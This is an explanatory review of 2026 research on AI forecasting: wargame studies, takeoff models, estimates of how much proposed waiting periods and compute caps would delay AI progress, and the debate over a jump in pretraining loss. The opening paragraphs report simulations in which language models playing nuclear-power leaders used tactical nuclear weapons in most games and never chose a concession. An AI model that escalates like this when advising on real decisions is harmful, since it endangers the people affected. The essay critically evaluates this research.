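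Newer models can be very aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and all of its games with one.

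These results matter if governments take advice from such models, but they don't show that models are more warlike than people, because no people played. The game may have encouraged escalation. Some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. The games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because a rule that simulated accidents replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one. Payne agrees that simulations like this need calibrating against human reasoning.

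*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared recent models with MBA students rather than experts. Groups of students and six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, chose actions in four simulations, on subjects such as Greenland and Taiwan. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about what random guessing would produce, since each decision had three to six options.

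Solopova and colleagues conclude that models and people diverge as a crisis develops, but the models may have diverged because they didn't know the results of the first round. The students discussed those results before choosing again, while the published instructions ask the models for both rounds in a single answer. The comparison also needs a figure for how often two groups of students agree with each other, because the models' 54% would be an excellent score if student groups agreed only half the time.

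Records of real crises avoid the problem of low stakes. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' choices in a simulated dispute over Greenland with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Those governments had a great deal to lose, but each faced a different crisis, so a mismatch between their choices and the models' could come from the situation rather than the model.

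### Which assumptions a game can test

Random assignment can show what causes people to change their behaviour inside a game, and race models differ on several such causes. For example, they differ on whether fear of a shared disaster makes rivals slow down. Domingos and Han's game can't test this, because a setback hurts only the winner. Researchers could change it so that both players lose everything after a setback, then randomly vary how much one player's caution reduces the risk. They could also vary how much of the prize the loser keeps, or whether players can see each other's progress, since race models also differ on whether seeing a rival's progress makes a race safer.

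These experiments cannot show how large the prize or the danger is in a real AI race, or how much one company's caution would reduce that danger. The experimenter chooses these numbers and tells them to the players. Real developers disagree about them, and a company that thinks the danger is 1% may behave differently from one that thinks it is 50%, even if both respond to incentives in the same way.

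The players and the stakes are different too. Someone on Prolific has two minutes to make each choice and can win about £2 in the race. An AI company has months, and its investors, safety staff and regulators may all want different things. Recruiting people who work at AI companies or in government would make the players more realistic, but they would still be playing for a prize the experimenter made up.

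## Simulations of AI progress and of proposals to slow it

Games can show whether players slow down, but not how long a slowdown by real developers would delay powerful AI. Forecasters estimate that delay with takeoff models. In late 2026, the AI Futures Project and others using its model published estimates for several proposals that companies and governments were discussing.

### How the AI Futures model works

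The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is built around "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train the leading AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company uses twice as much computing power and its software gets three times as much out of each chip, effective compute rises sixfold. The simulation then runs in a loop:

1. A forecast supplies the leading company's computing power and human staff at each date. Some of the computing power trains new AI systems and some runs experiments.
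2. As effective compute rises, AIs do more of the coding, so the company can set up experiments faster.
3. AIs also gain "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
4. The experiments make the software more efficient, though each improvement takes more research than the last.
5. Better software raises effective compute, which produces more capable AIs, and the loop returns to step 2.

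Faster coding helps less and less, because the company ends up waiting for experiments to finish. Late in the simulation, most of the acceleration comes from research taste.

The model reports when AI reaches certain milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace all the leading company's human coders |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Fully automates AI research, with taste equal to the best human researcher's |
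| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least matches top experts at virtually all mental work, so it could do nearly all white-collar jobs |
| Superintelligence | Is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

The pace of the last stages depends largely on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% longer than the last, five doublings take nearly four years. If each later one instead takes 30% less time, they take about 17 months. When the model uses one forecaster's median values and counts only improvements in taste, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But doublings get shorter in 38% of its simulations, and in 17% they shorten by at least 30%.

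This range is so wide because nobody has seen AI do all of the research. The AI Futures Project used the speed at which AIs have passed through the human range on other tasks to estimate how quickly taste improves. It says that only some of the model's numbers are based on data and the others are "intuitive guesses". It therefore runs many simulations, drawing new values for the uncertain numbers each time.

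A user of the project's online policy tool studies a policy by adding a rule to the baseline, for example that researchers may not use an AI system until 60 days after its training ends. The delay is the difference between the dates on which the runs with and without the rule reach a milestone. This delay varies widely with the uncertain numbers, and the published figure is the median.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

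In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the speed of automated AI development. In response, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes several options for the United States alone. One would bar companies from using an AI system for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training finished.

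Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, joined the calls in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their systems more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, he proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable system to improve later ones. He still rejected a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

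Anthropic also announced two delays of its own. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a 14-day waiting period. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

### How much time each proposal would buy

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Lifland (2026) published the AI Futures Project's estimates for the pretraining delay and the waiting periods in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) followed a day later with estimates for superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The AI Futures Project had already proposed a limit on computing power in Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

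| Change | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
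| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| At most 15% of computing power for capabilities research | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Postponing the training run by six weeks delays AI progress by only a few days, because research continues in the meantime and the run starts with better software. Lifland thinks the true delay to progress is slightly longer than in the model.

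Research also continues during the waiting periods, but with older AI. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day wait by supposing that Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add up to an 84-day delay if all research stopped during each one. Gould and Bostock get less than half of that because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

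Their results fit Lifland's well, with superintelligence delayed a little more than the milestones before it. Because both used the AI Futures Project's model, the agreement makes a mistake in running it less likely. But if the model exaggerates or understates how much AI speeds up research, both sets of estimates will be wrong in the same direction.

### Why a wait can cost more than its own length

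A much simpler model gives similar figures and makes the mechanism easier to see. Suppose the speed of AI research is proportional to the ability of the best AI that researchers are allowed to use, and that this ability grows eightfold in two years if they can use new models immediately. If they must wait until a model is 60 days old, reaching the same level takes 112 days longer, compared with 28 days longer for a 14-day wait. Using older models slows research, so the next models arrive later, and researchers must then wait to use those too.

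| Growth in AI ability | Time without a wait | Delay from a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 months | 35 days |
| Eightfold | 2 years | 112 days |
| Eightfold | 4 years | 118 days |

The last two rows show that a forecaster could be wrong by two years about when a milestone will arrive and still be nearly right about the delay, because an error that affects both runs equally cancels out when the analyst subtracts one date from the other. This is an advantage of estimating delays instead of dates.

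An error about how much AI contributes to research doesn't cancel out. If people did all the research, a ban on using new models for it would cause no delay. The estimates therefore depend on how much AI speeds up research, both now and at levels of ability that no AI has reached, which is the hardest number to observe.

They also depend on how companies apply the rule. Lifland calls it generous to assume that a 60–90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could keep using a series of slightly better ones. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment, while the estimate assumes that it lasts throughout takeoff. Whether rivals would also wait is a question for the race models, but if they don't, another company may reach the milestone on its original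 date.

### Limiting computing power

Larsen and Dean's 15% cap would change research much more. It covers any work that makes AI more capable, including experiments on algorithms, preparing data, training better models and running AI assistants to help with these tasks. In their example, such work takes 64% of a company's computing power. Starting in January 2027, the cap would shift most of that computing power to serving customers and to safety research.

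Cutting research computing by more than three quarters causes a delay of only a year because the company's total computing power keeps growing. If the total doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in his model of three racing labs, 15% of it will equal the original 64% after about 13 months. This rough calculation ignores everything except computing power, but the result is close to Larsen and Dean's figure. The delay depends heavily on the growth rate, and would be about two years if computing power doubled every year.

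They call their figure a rough estimate and admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. Much safety research also makes AI more useful, and a company under a cap would have a strong reason to label borderline work as safety.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues' *AI 2040* (2026) presents a scenario with a far longer delay than any of these, in which American and Chinese action moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The ten-year delay is part of a plan they recommend, not the result of simulating a policy.

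The AI Futures Project openly wants a stronger slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. The model's small estimates for Anthropic's measures support that view. This is no reason to dismiss the estimates, particularly since anyone can change the model's numbers online, but an estimate from a group with a different starting point would be stronger evidence than another run of this model.

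### Errors in the AI 2027 model

The project's first timeline model accompanied Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder. The forecasters replaced the model in December 2025, and the forecast date moved from January 2027 to December 2031 with the uncertain numbers set to their median values.

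| Reason for the change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI helping with research before the milestone | About 2 years later |
| New estimates of the model's numbers | About 1 year later |
| Slower growth of computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power, not just labour | About 1 year later |

The largest change corrected two mistakes. The old model implied that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though discoveries get harder to make. The forecasters had not noticed this assumption. A bug also inflated the estimate of how much AI would help before the milestone.

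They published these errors themselves, and Eli Lifland had already allowed for unknown ones by giving 2030 as his own median, later than the old model's December 2028. But the AI Futures Project says that changes to the model moved its forecasts more than new evidence about AI did. Anyone who had used the first model to estimate a policy's effect would have relied on a faulty account of how AI speeds up research, and varying the model's inputs would not have revealed the fault.

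### What one number can do to the date

The replacement still relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of coding task it can complete, measured by the time skilled people take. The forecasters extrapolated the trend in time horizons until it reached a length they considered sufficient for an automated coder.

The answer depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If the rest do too, the horizon grows about a thousandfold in five years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in the same five years. The two curves look similar at first, since the first three doublings take 18 months in one case and just over 16 in the other.

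METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this one number could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the right value. It recommends more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo had raised a similar problem in December, when he wondered whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one month or 100 years.

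METR's much simpler model predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032. This gives some support to the AI Futures Project's dates, because the model leaves out most of the detail and still produces a date in the same range. The result doesn't support the estimates of delay, because METR's model doesn't separate coding from research taste and so can't simulate the takeoff that follows.

### The switch to measuring speedups

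The forecasters accepted much of this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" and added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at these companies.

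Their simple version assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate:

months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median values are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

The present uplift is uncertain. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, and they may well have overestimated it. If the other two values stay the same, the automated coder arrives in September 2027 with an uplift of 4 and in spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04. This range is wide, but far narrower than 2028 to 2049.

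Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is better evidence than agreement between two runs with identical inputs, because revenue and programmers' speed are different measurements. But the methods only determine how much effective compute an automated coder requires. They share the rest of the model, including the part that simulates what happens afterwards.

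The three forecasters still disagreed. Their median dates for an automated coder, if companies go as fast as they can, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 90th percentile was 2070. Eight months earlier, his median had been mid-2032.

They also changed the model so that a company has to train a new AI before it benefits from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Without this step, the model could hardly have estimated the effect of postponing a training run.

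### How AI 2027 has fared so far

Lifland and colleagues checked AI 2027 against events in August 2026 and found that events were unfolding about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event predicted for April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between about July 2027 and February 2028. This is a good result for such a detailed forecast, though the forecasters were assessing their own work. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later.

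By November some people thought that AI progress had overtaken the scenario. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) cites a calculation by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as it does around March 2027 in the scenario. This doesn't necessarily contradict the August figure, because the calculation covers only one quantity and comes three months later.

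The calculation starts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind that assessment. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people with inside access can't confidently determine the number that matters most to a takeoff model.

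The scenario's good start is also weak evidence about the takeoff, which the estimates of delay depend on. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't trust the model "that much" on dates and trusted it even less on takeoff speeds. He expected little evidence about takeoff in the following year.

### Other forecasts of AI

Most other forecasters expected slower AI progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions in October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

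Todd also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. The four drivers of progress he named, including pretraining, have all kept working so far, but AI improved faster than his figures for the end of 2026 implied.

This is a good reason not to assume that a forecast is exaggerated just because it sounds extreme. But it doesn't show whose method is best, because all these predictions concern one technology over one period. If progress had slowed for some reason that affected every company, the superforecasters would have looked better than the company heads in the same review. Todd also didn't score any predictions about the effect of a policy.

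Longer-range models have mostly given earlier dates as new data arrived. According to the AI Futures Project, Tom Davidson's takeoff model originally put artificial general intelligence in 2040, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated figures for computing power and algorithms. The project also credits forecasts based on the brain's computing power with a "surprisingly good track record", though its examples include Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match humans by 2010 and later changed the date to 2040.

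### The sudden change in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for the pretraining loss of its models since 2022, suggesting that the pace of progress had changed. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

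At the new rate, nine months bring as much improvement as more than five years did before. A line fitted to the figures up to the end of 2025 would have matched them well but forecast 2026 very poorly. This looks like a structural break, although the two slopes and the date of the change all come from only 13 models, all trained by one company.

One possible cause is that AI had begun to speed up AI research, as takeoff models predict. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If this explanation is right, the improvement should slow down again once the company has caught up.

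Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of AI capability don't show the same break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Loss can therefore change quickly while the finished products improve at their usual pace, or the reverse.

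Anthropic's models began improving faster on one of these indices in late 2025, and this too has more than one explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models had a similar, roughly twofold acceleration in 2024, when AI coding assistants were too weak to have caused it. The likely cause was large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic may have adopted it a year later, in which case each company sped up once and no feedback loop is needed to explain Anthropic's acceleration.

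OpenAI's 13 figures fit both explanations, but which one is right matters for the proposals to slow down. If AI assistants caused the acceleration, a rule that keeps new models out of research would address the cause, and the delays in the table might even be too short. If the companies were catching up on pretraining or adopting reinforcement learning, the rule would have done little to prevent the acceleration.

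Figures for the next year or two could help to show whether the fast pace comes from a catch-up, which should fade even if AI assistants keep improving, or from a feedback loop, which should keep the pace high or raise it further. Records of how much faster researchers work with AI would help more. Companies could collect these by randomly assigning some teams to use an older model for a few weeks. This would test the waiting period on a small scale, and anyone could compare the result with the model's prediction.
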